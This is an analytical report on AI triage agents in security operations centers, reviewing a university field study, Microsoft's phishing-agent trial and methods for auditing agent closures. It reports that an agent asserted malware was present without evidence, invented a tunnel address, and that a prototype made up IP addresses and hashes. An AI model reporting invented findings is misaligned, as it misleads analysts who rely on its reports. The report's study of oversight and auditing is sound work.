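A screenshot proves what a service returned, but not that the agent looked up the right thing. In one case, a Windows computer had contacted a public website that tells visitors their own IP address. Some password-stealing malware does the same, and the alert linked to a VirusTotal page about one such program as background reading. The agent found no trace of that program on the computer, but it looked the program up on VirusTotal and reported it as if it were there. A genuine screenshot of the VirusTotal page would have made this false conclusion look better supported.

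Sometimes the decisive evidence is in a record that the agent has not examined. Banstola and colleagues describe an alert for a possible attack on a database through a web server. The agent relied on the detection rule and VirusTotal's reputation data, called the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the server. The analyst told it to check the actual traffic. One line from the log showed that the supposed attack was a request for a picture with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, which had matched a rule about the database command REVERSE.

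### Analysts kept the evidence but often changed the verdict

Analysts used the agent's text in 98 of the 108 reports (91%) and left it essentially unchanged in 35 of those. They agreed with its verdict in 72 cases (67%) and kept its recommended action in 74 (69%).

| Agent's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" | Analyst removed the recommended action |
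|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

The overall percentages make it look as if analysts agreed with the agent's judgement more than they did. In 38 cases, the agent gave a benign verdict and recommended doing nothing, and analysts agreed every time. In the other 70, they kept the verdict 34 times and the recommendation 36 times, or about half the time. They changed 36 verdicts, making 34 of them less serious.

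Analysts who removed the agent's recommendation rarely rejected its investigation. Reports without the recommendation had a median score of 94%, compared with 97% for those that kept it. These analysts typically pasted in the whole draft and deleted the last few sentences.

Some of the disagreement comes from the meaning of "malicious". In four of the seven cases where the agent wrote "malicious" and the analyst filed "benign", the firewall had already blocked the traffic. The agent was judging the sender's intent, while the analyst seems to have been judging whether the university had a problem. Yang and colleagues avoided this confusion by counting failed attack attempts separately from benign triggers. An agent could do the same by stating whether the activity was hostile, whether it succeeded, and whether anything still needs to be done.

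The last point would also have helped in two cases where the analyst agreed that the activity was malicious but removed the recommendation because someone had already disabled the account or blocked the traffic.

### Fifteen alerts about tunnels

Of the 26 alerts that the agent labeled uncertain and analysts closed as benign, 15 came from a single detection rule. The rule flags web addresses that the internet company Cloudflare gives to temporary tunnels. A tunnel makes a program on one computer reachable from the internet without opening the firewall. A student might use one to show a classmate a website running on their laptop.

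The addresses are easy to recognise because each is four ordinary words joined by hyphens, followed by trycloudflare.com. A browser normally sends the site's name before encryption begins, so the rule can match the address without reading the rest of the traffic.

In the study's sample alert, the sender reported tunnel traffic but could not establish its cause, noted that attackers also use such tunnels, and asked the university to confirm that the traffic was legitimate. The agent could not establish the cause either, so it called the alert uncertain and passed it to an analyst. The analyst closed the alert, knowing that students often set up tunnels.

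The researchers attribute this kind of caution to a missing base rate, not to poor reasoning. The agent had looked up what it could, but none of its tools showed that tunnels are normal on this network. Practitioners in the interviews had complained about similar gaps in context.

But even if tunnels are ordinary, analysts can be wrong to close every alert about them. The rule detects a device contacting a tunnel address, which doesn't show who set up the tunnel. In the earlier cost example, a review was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 0.11%, so these alerts would deserve a quick look even if only 0.2% of them came from real attacks. Fifteen cases are too few to establish such a low rate. Even if someone had confirmed that all 15 were harmless, the true rate of attacks could be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. The analysts were presumably drawing on many more cases,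 but the study doesn't report how many or how they had turned out.

Nor did analysts always treat tunnels as harmless. In one conversation, an analyst told the agent to "change the report to block trycloudflare".

### One question with a stored answer

An agent could ask about the tunnels once and store the answer, as in the nightly backups example. The study did not test this, so the design that follows is inferred from its results.

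On the first tunnel alert, the agent would finish its lookups and then ask the analyst, "Are Cloudflare tunnels normal on devices that belong to students?" It would store the answer with its limits:

- *Applies to:* this detection rule, on devices registered to students and connected to the student network.
- *Answer:* tunnels are common here and usually harmless.
- *Source:* the analyst's name, the date and the ticket.
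- *Expires:* at the end of term.
- *Does not apply if:* the device has set off another alert in the past week, keeps contacting the address day and night, or has no known owner.

On later alerts, the agent would still identify the device and check the exceptions. If none applied, it would close the alert. Otherwise, it would escalate the alert with the stored answer attached. The 15 escalations would have taken two and a half hours at ten minutes each, while answering the question takes a minute or two.

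The analyst can say only how common tunnels are, so for an unusual case the agent should suggest phoning the device's owner to ask whether they set up the tunnel.

An attacker could benefit from the stored answer without knowing it exists. *NodeSnake Malware Campaign* (Forret and Moller, 2025) analysed malware found at two British universities in January and March 2025. The malware gave attackers remote control of infected computers and contacted its servers through Cloudflare addresses of the same four-word form. An infected student laptop could set off the same alert as a student's web project, and the agent might close the alert. An attacker who knew about the stored answer could infect student devices first and try to reach more valuable machines from there.

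The exceptions reduce this risk but don't remove it. The second version of the malware contacted its servers every ten seconds to five minutes, which should look different from a student testing a website for an afternoon. Both versions also set themselves to start with Windows, the first under the name "ChromeUpdater". That would be a stronger clue, but the SOC may have no monitoring software on a student's own laptop.

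The stored answer should apply to registered devices rather than to individual tunnel addresses. The security company Proofpoint, quoted by SecurityWeek, says attackers can set up and remove these tunnels quickly, which makes fixed lists of blocked addresses less useful. A fixed list of permitted addresses would have the same weakness.

Analysts can easily word an exception too broadly. One told the agent that everything ending in the university's own domain name "is not malicious". That may have been true for that ticket, but as a permanent rule it could hide an attacker who had taken over one of the university's servers. An expiry date limits how long such a mistake can last and makes someone reconsider the exception when the students and their devices have changed.

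### Instructions that analysts wrote themselves

Analysts could also edit the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a language model receives before each task. This let them change the order of the searches, the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry, and the layout of the report. They kept several versions of the prompt and switched between them.

| Instructions | Tickets | Median share of wording kept |
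|---|---|---|
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% |
| Default with a new layout | 15 | 94.2% |
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% |

The researchers conclude that analysts trust an agent more when they shape it more. But trust could also have come first, since analysts who already liked the agent had more reason to write instructions for it. The new default, in the middle row, changed only the report's layout, yet it scored close to the analysts' own versions. A simpler explanation, then, is that much of the difference may be due to formatting, which doesn't affect whether a verdict is right.

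Analysts sent the agent further messages on only 17 of the 108 tickets, most often to ask for raw evidence or a different format. On the rest, they waited for the draft and then decided what to use.

Letting analysts choose the layout carries little risk, but letting them choose which checks to skip is more dangerous. Some analysts at this SOC stop looking up outside addresses once they see a plausible harmless explanation, such as a software update. An agent that copied this habit would repeat it on every ticket. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* that an agent that learns from analysts could reinforce or amplify their biases. A SOC could let analysts change the layout themselves but require a second person to approve any instruction that removes a check.

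### How much time the agent saved

All three main users said the agent saved them time, but the measurements are weak. One analyst took a median of 7.6 minutes per ticket with the agent and estimated about 15 minutes by hand. Another took 9.9 minutes, against an estimate of 10 to 20. The third took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 minutes for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. That analyst said the agent saved ten minutes per ticket, which is more than the 8 minutes estimated for an entire routine ticket.

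The recorded times included interruptions, so the actual working times were probably shorter. But analysts chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have chosen the easier ones.

Banstola and colleagues had earlier worked through eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They report an average time saving of about 40%, though the saving calculated from their total published times is 36%. The agent saved 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand but only 4% on the four they first did with the agent, because they already knew each case the second time. Alternating the order helps balance this effect, but eight tickets are very few, and the people using the agent had built it.

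### Missing facts, an invented address and deleted doubts

On 12 tickets, analysts had to fill in the device, the user or the content of the traffic because the agent's tools had found nothing. These gaps were at least visible, so the agent could have asked about each one.

Two other failures were equally visible because both tool calls returned errors. The agent once gave an IP address to a tool that accepts only domain names, and once called a tool by a name that didn't exist.

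A fabrication on one of the tunnel tickets was much harder to notice. The agent flagged a tunnel address as suspicious, although the address was not in the alert or any search result. It had the expected four-word form and looked like any other finding in the draft. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from.

The researchers count this as the only fabrication in 108 tickets. A stricter count might include the malware that the agent wrongly said was on the Windows computer. Albanese and colleagues found that an earlier prototype with a different model did worse, giving invented or irrelevant details on two of ten tickets. It sometimes made up IP addresses, domain names or file fingerprints and then looked them up, which produced incorrect reports.

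Ordinary software could catch many of these mistakes by checking, before an analyst sees a draft, that every address and file fingerprint appears in the original alert or in a record that a tool returned. The check must ignore results that only repeat the agent's own search term, or an invented address would pass once the agent had looked it up. The check would not have caught the mistake about the Windows computer, because the alert did include the malware's fingerprint as background.

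Information was also lost after the agent had reported it correctly. In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the agent's statement of uncertainty and closed the alert as benign. The analyst often had a good reason, such as knowing about the tunnels. But unless the report gives that reason, the next reader can't tell whether anyone resolved the doubt. One sentence would be enough, such as "Closed because tunnels are common on student devices; owner not contacted."

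This will matter more if agents learn from old tickets, which Banstola and colleagues plan to try. The edited reports contain 26 confident benign verdicts where the available evidence had been incomplete. An agent trained on them could learn to leave out the doubt without learning the local fact that justified leaving it out.

### Did analysts trust the agent too much?

The researchers think their observations ease the worry that analysts will trust an agent too much. Analysts refused to rely on the text until they could see the screenshots, often changed verdicts and recommendations, and caught the invented address. This is good evidence that they didn't accept everything, but the conditions were favourable.

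Analysts used the agent voluntarily, so they could work by hand on any ticket they found too unusual for it. The agent was an experiment without official approval, and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers acknowledge that trust may change if a SOC formally adopts such a system. Analysts might then check less because they assume somebody else has tested it.

The managers admitted only analysts with at least six months' experience in the SOC because they were more likely to notice mistakes. The study therefore can't show how a new student would have used the same drafts. Even these experienced analysts showed signs of growing reliance. Near the end of the study, one said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion" (the researchers' name for the agent).

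The most serious gap is that nobody independently established which verdicts were correct, so an analyst's disagreement with the agent doesn't show that the agent was wrong. Nearly all the changes rated an alert as less serious, and an analyst who assumed that most alerts were harmless would have produced the same pattern without checking much.

The 38 benign verdicts matter most here because analysts accepted all of them. They may all have been correct, but the result would be the same if the agent and the analyst had both missed an attack.

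The researchers suggest hiring independent analysts to repeat some of the tickets. That would help, but with only 38 benign verdicts, the true error rate could be nearly 8% even if the reviewers found no mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the agent's benign verdicts are wrong, the reviewers would have to check about 300 and find no mistakes.

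## Microsoft's trial of a phishing triage agent

The university study couldn't measure how often analysts accept a wrong "benign" verdict, because nobody had established which verdicts were wrong. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, solved this problem by deliberately inserting wrong verdicts. The trial tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into revealing a password or opening malware. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, but one of the trial's main results is unfavorable to the agent.

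### Twenty-five emails and two planted errors

Bono began with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers examined them closely and judged 11 to be malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so analysts had no mistakes to catch.

Bono therefore planted ten misses and five false alarms. For each miss, he took a malicious email, changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious", and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. For example, he gave a fake message from Microsoft 365 the explanation for a real one. He made the false alarms by a similar method.

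The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft. Each judged 25 emails, of which five were malicious, including one planted miss, and 20 were harmless, including one planted false alarm. Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

- The *control* group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The *aware* group (56) saw the five emails that the agent called malicious first, then the other 20. They saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its explanation. Bono told them that "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" verdicts about 95%.
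- The *blind* group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but without verdicts, explanations or any mention of AI.

For each email, the analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the message's text and code, its links and a safe copy of any attachment. They then had to choose "malicious" or "non-malicious" and could not go back. A correct answer earned four points on a malicious email and one on a harmless email. Their pay depended on points and speed.

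### Most of the gain came from a shorter queue

Microsoft's documentation says the agent closes reports it judges to be false alarms and leaves the others open for an analyst. In the trial, however, the aware group judged all 25 emails. Bono calculated that if they had seen only the emails the agent flagged, they would have found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

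That figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes and that 11.8% of reported emails are malicious, as in the original 93. With the planted errors and 20% malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1 times, partly because the agent has fewer harmless emails to remove.

Bono attributes 83% of the 6.5-fold gain (78% to 87% across his scenarios) to removing harmless emails from the queue, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The effect of removing harmless emails is mostly arithmetic. If one email in 8.5 is malicious and a perfect agent removes all the others, analysts see 8.5 times as many malicious emails per email opened, even if they work no faster.

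The measure also leaves out attacks that the agent closes. It multiplies the share of flagged emails that are malicious by the share of those that analysts recognise, then divides by the average time per email. An agent that closed half of all phishing emails would therefore score as well as a perfect one if everything it flagged was malicious.

Bono separately reports the share of attacks caught. The control group caught 79%. The aware group would have caught 88% with a perfect agent, but only 70% with the planted errors. After he adjusts for the analysts' experience, the aware group's loss relative to the control group shrinks from nine percentage points to four and is not statistically significant. He concludes that the agent raises productivity without reducing protection. The data are too weak to support this, because a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.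 Even the adjusted loss is larger than the three points he gives, in one of his research questions, as an example of an acceptable change.

*Microsoft Ignite 2025* (Pinkston, 2025), the post that announced the agent's general release, lists "6.5X more malicious alerts" among the early results but leaves out "per minute". Without those words, the figure reads as an increase in the total number found. The control group had already found 79% of the malicious emails, so no agent could have increased that total by more than about 27%. The post also leaves out what happened when the agent was wrong.

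### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

The table shows how often analysts misjudged each kind of email. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how hard the emails were without help.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's mistake | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Called an attack harmless | 12% | 18% |
| "Not malicious", correct | Called a harmless email an attack | 14% | 35% |
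| "Malicious", planted error | Called a harmless email an attack | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", planted error | Called an attack harmless | 46% | 17% |

When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 46% of the aware analysts (about 26 of 56) missed it, compared with 17% of the control group (about nine of 52). Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between 12 and 46 percentage points, so automation bias was clearly present but its size is uncertain.

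The planted false alarms produced no significant difference in mistakes. Bono takes this as evidence that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one such email, and the data can't rule out an increase in mistakes of up to 24 percentage points. The university analysts showed a similar pattern, though. They sometimes changed the agent's other verdicts but never its benign ones.

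Accepting a "not malicious" verdict was often a sensible choice under the trial's rules. Malicious emails were worth four points and harmless ones were worth one, so answering "malicious" made sense only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. Bono had told the aware group that the chance after a "not malicious" verdict was about 5%. Analysts therefore needed fairly strong evidence to overrule the agent, and looking for it slowed them down. A real SOC would normally want them to overrule it on much weaker evidence, because a missed attack does far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

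The same tendency helped analysts recognise harmless emails, and their false alarms fell from 35% to 14%. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to give one answer. Its usual measure of ability, *d′*, compares the share of attacks that people recognise with the share of harmless cases they call attacks. On emails that the agent called harmless, *d′* is about 1.3 for the control group and 1.2 for the aware group. These values are rough because they come from group averages. They suggest that the verdict mainly made analysts readier to answer "harmless" and had little effect on their ability to tell attacks from harmless emails.

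### Could the order of the emails explain it?

The planted miss could appear anywhere in the control group's queue. In the aware group's queue, it was always among the last 20 emails, where it was the only malicious one. The prevalence effect, in which people miss more threats when threats are rare, might therefore have made the aware group miss more attacks even without the verdicts. It could also explain the group's lower rate of false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that false alarms also fall when threats are rare.

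The blind group's results could show whether the verdicts or the order caused the difference, because this group had the same order but no verdicts. If it missed about 17% of the planted attacks, the verdicts caused the difference, and if it missed about 46%, the order did. Bono used this group's answers to divide the productivity gain, but the paper gives neither the group's accuracy nor its times for each kind of verdict. The appendix adds only the group's experience levels and a picture of its task page.

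People have little time to get used to rare threats over twenty emails, so the order probably explains only part of a difference this large. Publishing one more column of the table would let readers measure how much.

The blind group's times would also help to interpret another of Bono's results. The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email than the control group, and he thinks the agent helped them focus on real threats. But four of the aware group's five malicious emails were among the first five they saw, when they were still learning the task, so they might have spent longer on those emails even without an agent.

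The published times are also labeled as seconds but are almost certainly minutes. The table lists 2.8 seconds per malicious email and 1.8 per harmless one for the aware group, which is too short even to open the folder. The numbers are consistent with each other, because five emails at 2.8 and 20 at 1.8 add up to 50, close to the 50.5 listed for the whole queue. The labeling error doesn't affect the percentages.

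The planted misses were also artificial, because they used emails that the agent had recognised as malicious. Attacks that an agent really misses are probably harder for people to spot too, so analysts in both groups might miss more of them, which could narrow the gap. But an explanation the agent wrote for the email itself might be more convincing than a borrowed one. With one planted miss per analyst and no feedback, the trial can't show whether people become more careful after an agent has misled them.

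### Hide the closed emails, or hide the verdict?

Bono concludes that analysts should not see emails that the agent judged harmless. He argues that analysts mostly agree with the agent, so their review takes time and adds little protection. Hiding these emails would also keep the agent's wrong verdicts from swaying analysts, but only because analysts would not see the emails and so could not correct the mistakes.

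The same numbers support a different policy, in which analysts review some of the closed emails without seeing the agent's verdict. Suppose 100 malicious emails arrive and the agent flags 80 of them, as in the trial.

| Review of the emails the agent closed | Found among the 80 flagged | Found among the 20 closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| All, with the verdict visible | 70 | 11 | 81 |
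| All, with the verdict hidden | 70 | 17 | 87 |

The last row assumes that reviewers do as well as the control group. Reviewers who check the closed emails find 11 more of every 100 attacks, even when they can see the verdict, which is more than a minimal benefit.

The main difficulty with reviewing every email the agent closes is the amount of work. If 1,000 emails were reported and 11.9% were malicious, the share Bono found in Microsoft's live operations, an agent with the planted error rates would close about 881, including 24 attacks. At the control group's 2.4 minutes per harmless email, reviewing all 881 would take about 35 hours. Reviewers who couldn't see the agent's verdict would find about 20 of the 24 attacks, but at the control group's error rate they would also wrongly flag about 300 harmless emails. Analysts who know their own company's mail would probably raise fewer false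 alarms than outsiders did. Still, few SOCs would buy an agent and then repeat all its work, so reviewing a sample is more realistic.

Checking closed alerts matters more as agents take on other kinds of alerts. Microsoft now offers the same agent, in preview, for some cloud and identity alerts, including one for suspicious inbox rules like the forwarding rule in the finance director example, but Bono's trial tested only phishing emails. The agent's performance page shows its daily activity, the average time it takes to triage an alert and the computing capacity it uses, but the documentation lists no miss rate. The software couldn't calculate one by itself, because somebody first has to find out which of the closed alerts were attacks.

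### How many closed alerts to check

Suppose analysts check *n* randomly chosen closures and find no missed attacks. If a share *m* of all closures are really attacks, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit for *m* of about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, calls this the "rule of three". Doctors use it when a trial has found no cases of a side effect.

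| Upper limit on missed attacks, as a share of closures | Closures to check, with no misses found | Time at 2.4 minutes each | Time at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 12 hours | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 120 hours | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,200 hours | 5,000 hours |

Auditing 300 closed alerts would be enough to detect an agent as inaccurate as the one simulated in the trial. Attacks would make up 2.7% of the alerts it closed, so the sample would contain about eight attacks.

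The same audit is almost useless for rarer attacks. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, only ten were attacks. An agent that closed all 10,000 without looking at them would be wrong in only 0.1% of its closures, and a random sample of 300 would contain no attacks about 74% of the time. Analysts would have to check 30,000 closures to show that an agent closes fewer than about one of those ten attacks a day.

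The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every missed attack they see. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the checks were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. On Bono's figures, reviewers who catch 83% of the misses, as the control group did, need to check about 360 closures to establish the 1% limit, while reviewers who can see the verdict and catch only 54% need to check about 560. Hiding the verdict therefore makes the audit more reliable and reduces the number of closures to check, though sorting out the reviewers' false alarms could offset some of that saving.

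Each type of alert needs its own sample, because 300 error-free phishing closures are no evidence that the agent handles stolen accounts well. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, applies the rule separately to groups such as older patients. A SOC could do the same for phishing emails, cloud alerts and logins.

Some companies already re-check a share of their alerts. Expel's *How to measure SOC quality* says the security provider reviews 20 of about 500 alerts a day, with separate samples for investigations and incidents. At that pace, reviewing 300 alerts takes 15 days. Tevet (2025), in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC*, says that analysts at Intezer, which sells an AI system for SOCs, evaluate a random 5% of all the alerts it processes. For an agent that closes 9,870 alerts a day, 5% would be nearly 500 alerts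 a day, or more than 80 hours of review at ten minutes each. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, not from independent tests of how many missed attacks these reviews find.

### Reviewing without the verdict

Microsoft's agent writes its classification and reasoning into the incident record and adds its own tag, so an analyst who opens the record to review a closure will see what the agent decided. For a blind review, the SOC would need to give the analyst a copy that contains the original alert and the evidence, but not the classification, the reasoning or the closed status.

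The review queue should also include some alerts that the agent escalated. If it contained only alerts the agent had closed, reviewers would soon work out that the agent had judged them all harmless, which would put them in much the same position as the aware group.

After the reviewer records a verdict, the SOC can reveal the agent's. If the two disagree, a more experienced analyst should decide, with both sets of reasons available. This second step could take longer than the first. At the control group's error rate, reviewers would wrongly object to about 100 of 300 closed emails, and spending ten minutes on each would add nearly 17 hours to the 12 hours spent on the first step.

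### Planted attacks

A SOC can measure an agent's misses with much less work by giving it known attacks than by checking a random sample of its closures, because every test case is informative. If the agent escalates all of 300 varied, independent test attacks, the rule of three puts the share of attacks of that kind that it misses below about 1%. This share is what the SOC most wants to know. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, so an agent could pass and still close every alert about a new kind of attack.

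Planted attacks can also test the reviewers. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the picture learn immediately that it was a test, and those who miss too many of them have to do more training.

Such tests may make people better at finding real threats, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 102 students to look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that always had one, and gave feedback on those, the students found more Ts on the ordinary screens without raising noticeably more false alarms.

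When students had to look for two letters, they improved most on the one that had appeared more often in the extra screens. A SOC that plants only fake login pages might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting them but no better at spotting fraudulent invoices.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports less encouraging results. Chen and Howe used simple artificial images and volunteers who were not radiologists to compare planted targets with the Australian practice of having two people read each breast scan independently. Planting targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of the two experiments, people with planted targets found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical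 trial.

Planted attacks are therefore more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted attacks, the SOC can roughly estimate how many missed attacks its audit overlooks. The SOC should tell reviewers which cases were tests before anyone locks an account or calls a client.

### Checking the riskiest closures more often

Analysts can also save time by taking more of the sample from closures that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent closes 10,000 alerts in a month, including 30 attacks, and 24 of those attacks are among the 1,000 closures with the weakest evidence. A random sample of 300 would contain about one missed attack. If analysts took 250 from the weak group and 50 from the rest, the sample would contain about six.

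The SOC has to correct for the weighted sampling when it estimates the overall miss rate. Each closure sampled from the weak group represents four closures, but each of the 50 sampled from the rest represents 180. A single miss among those 50 would suggest 180 missed attacks in the month, which is far too rough an estimate to rely on. Weighted sampling is good for finding examples of the agent's mistakes, but a SOC that also wants a reliable miss rate needs a large enough random sample.

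Two tests give some evidence about which closures are riskiest. The counts from Tsegai and colleagues' benchmark imply that, across the five standard methods, alerts closed without any retrieved records were about twice as likely to be attack alerts as other closed alerts. Miss rates also varied by type of case in Begimher and colleagues' test, where Amazon's agent missed fewer than 1% of brute-force attacks, in which someone tries many passwords, but 6% of attacks in the misconfiguration category.

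A second agent could help choose the sample. AIDA escalated 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five standard methods had closed, so closures that a differently designed agent would have escalated are worth a person's attention. Expel's *How we built this* describes a simpler division for identity alerts. The company's model automatically closes clearly benign alerts, some of which go to quality review, and analysts take a quick look at those it labels only "likely benign".

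## Experiments on explanations, confidence scores and prepared investigations

In Bono's trial, analysts saw the agent's verdict on each email and could open its explanation, so the results don't show which of the two influenced them. An escalation can also include a confidence score, a selection of the evidence or a complete written investigation. Researchers have tested all of these, but many of the experiments measure how much people trust the AI, and trust can rise without decisions improving. Few of the experiments include enough wrong outputs to show how people respond to them.

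### A complete investigation by an agent

The largest of these experiments is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes cloud security. In July and August 2025, the CSA randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to use either Dropzone AI's agent or two ordinary tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel.

All participants investigated the same two alerts. One concerned access to files in Amazon's S3 storage service. The other reported failed logins to Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts, and suggested that someone was trying stolen passwords. Both alerts had already passed a first triage, according to Dropzone AI, so they resemble the escalations that a Tier 2 analyst receives. The Cloud Security Alliance counted an answer as accurate if the participant correctly judged whether the case needed further action.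 The table gives the results from its blog post about the trial, *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025).

| | S3 alert | Entra alert |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate with the agent | 97% | 85% |
| Accurate without it | 68% | 63% |
| Difference | 29 points | 22 points |
| Faster with the agent by | 45% | 61% |

Other accounts of the trial give different accuracy figures. The Cloud Security Alliance's press release (2025) puts the 22% gain in the first scenario and the 29% gain in the second. More seriously, Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* lists 86% and 81% for the group without the agent, which would reduce the differences to 11 and 4 points. If the two groups were about equal in size, a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. The gain in speed is more certain because all the accounts agree on it.

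CSA's press release and blog post don't mention any wrong output from the agent. According to the report, as quoted by Virtualization Review, the trial used alerts "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding", so the agent's finding was apparently correct both times. If so, an analyst who checked everything would have got the same score as one who accepted everything, and the trial can't measure automation bias. It may show a little of the opposite problem, analysts rejecting correct findings, because 15% of the people with the agent still misjudged the Entra alert.

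A rough calculation shows how much the disputed figures matter. People with the agent were right 91% of the time on average. Suppose the agent had made mistakes and they had copied every one. To match the other group's accuracy, the agent would have needed to be right in at least 72% of cases on CSA's figures, or 92% on Virtualization Review's. Even this calculation favors the agent, because overall accuracy treats a missed attack as no worse than a false alarm.

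Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4 across the two alerts combined, though on CSA's figures the group without the agent was wrong about a third of the time. A SOC therefore can't rely on analysts' confidence to show which decisions need a second look. Virtualization Review reads the similar ratings as a sign that the agent created no false assurance.

CSA also scored each written answer on seven steps that experts considered necessary. From the first alert to the second, this score fell by 29% without the agent and 16% with it. CSA attributes the declines to fatigue, but two investigations are much less tiring than a shift, and the second alert may have been harder to write up. The agent's users also had a finished investigation to draw on, so their scores partly reflect how thorough the agent was.

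Dropzone, a corporate member of CSA, supported the project and had an interest in the result. Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study independent but also says it released it "in partnership with" CSA. CSA says its own researchers analysed the data and that Dropzone had no influence on the content. That makes the trial more credible than a vendor's own test, but it covers only one product and two alerts.

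### A shorter list of evidence

ContextBuddy only suggests which evidence to look at and leaves the verdict to the analyst. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) trained it on records of earlier investigations so that it would learn which evidence analysts request for each kind of alert. Because real records were scarce, they first trained programs to act as analysts and used the records those programs produced.

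They then tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system. Each person classified 12 alerts from recorded network traffic, four in each of three conditions. In the first, they saw all available measurements, such as packet counts and content size. In the second, they saw only ContextBuddy's selection, and in the third, they could switch between the two. Charts showed how strongly each measurement pointed towards or away from each type of attack, without recommending an answer.

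| | All evidence | ContextBuddy's selection | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Confidence in own answer | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Trust in the explanations (rating) | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |
| Mental effort (rating) | 3.53 | 3.36 | 3.88 |

The selection raised correct answers from 34 of 52 to 45 of 52. This effect is large (*r* = 0.83) and unlikely to be chance, but seven of the 11 extra correct answers were on one kind of alert, benign traffic that looked like an attack. All 13 people had misjudged that traffic when they saw all the evidence. On real attacks, correct answers rose from 22 of 26 to 25 of 26. People trusted the explanations slightly more when they saw all the evidence, even though they did worse.

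It is less clear why people did so badly when they could switch. They always did this condition last, so they may have been tired. They also said that the two views sometimes suggested different answers, and beginners had little basis for choosing between them. Experienced analysts might do better, but they would still need the full record to notice what the selection has left out.

ContextBuddy's own classifications were right for nine of the 12 alerts, and its three mistakes were all on benign alerts. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a selection makes an attack look harmless, which is the more dangerous error. The simulated analysts switched to a new answer whenever ContextBuddy's extra evidence made their classifier more confident. This usually helped, but they also reversed about 15 correct decisions, including four about real attacks, which is a hint that selections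 can mislead analysts in this way.

### Four ways to explain a verdict

A selection of evidence leaves the reasoning to the analyst, whereas most AI tools for SOCs give a recommendation and explain it. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, compared four styles of explanation:

- A *confidence bar* shows how likely the AI considers its answer.
- A *rationale* gives the reasoning in two or three sentences.
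- A *counterfactual* says what would have changed the recommendation. For example, the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address had not been on a list of known threats. Sliders let the user try other changes.
- A *hybrid* shows the confidence bar and opens the rationale on request.

The participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background. Each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. They rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about mental demand, effort and frustration.

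| | Confidence bar | Rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Answers changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The hybrid led to about 16 more correct answers than the confidence bar alone, out of 96 judgements per style. The published test implies a large effect of style on accuracy (a partial eta-squared of 0.44) and a slightly larger one on workload (0.50). The difference in accuracy between the hybrid and the counterfactual could be due to chance.

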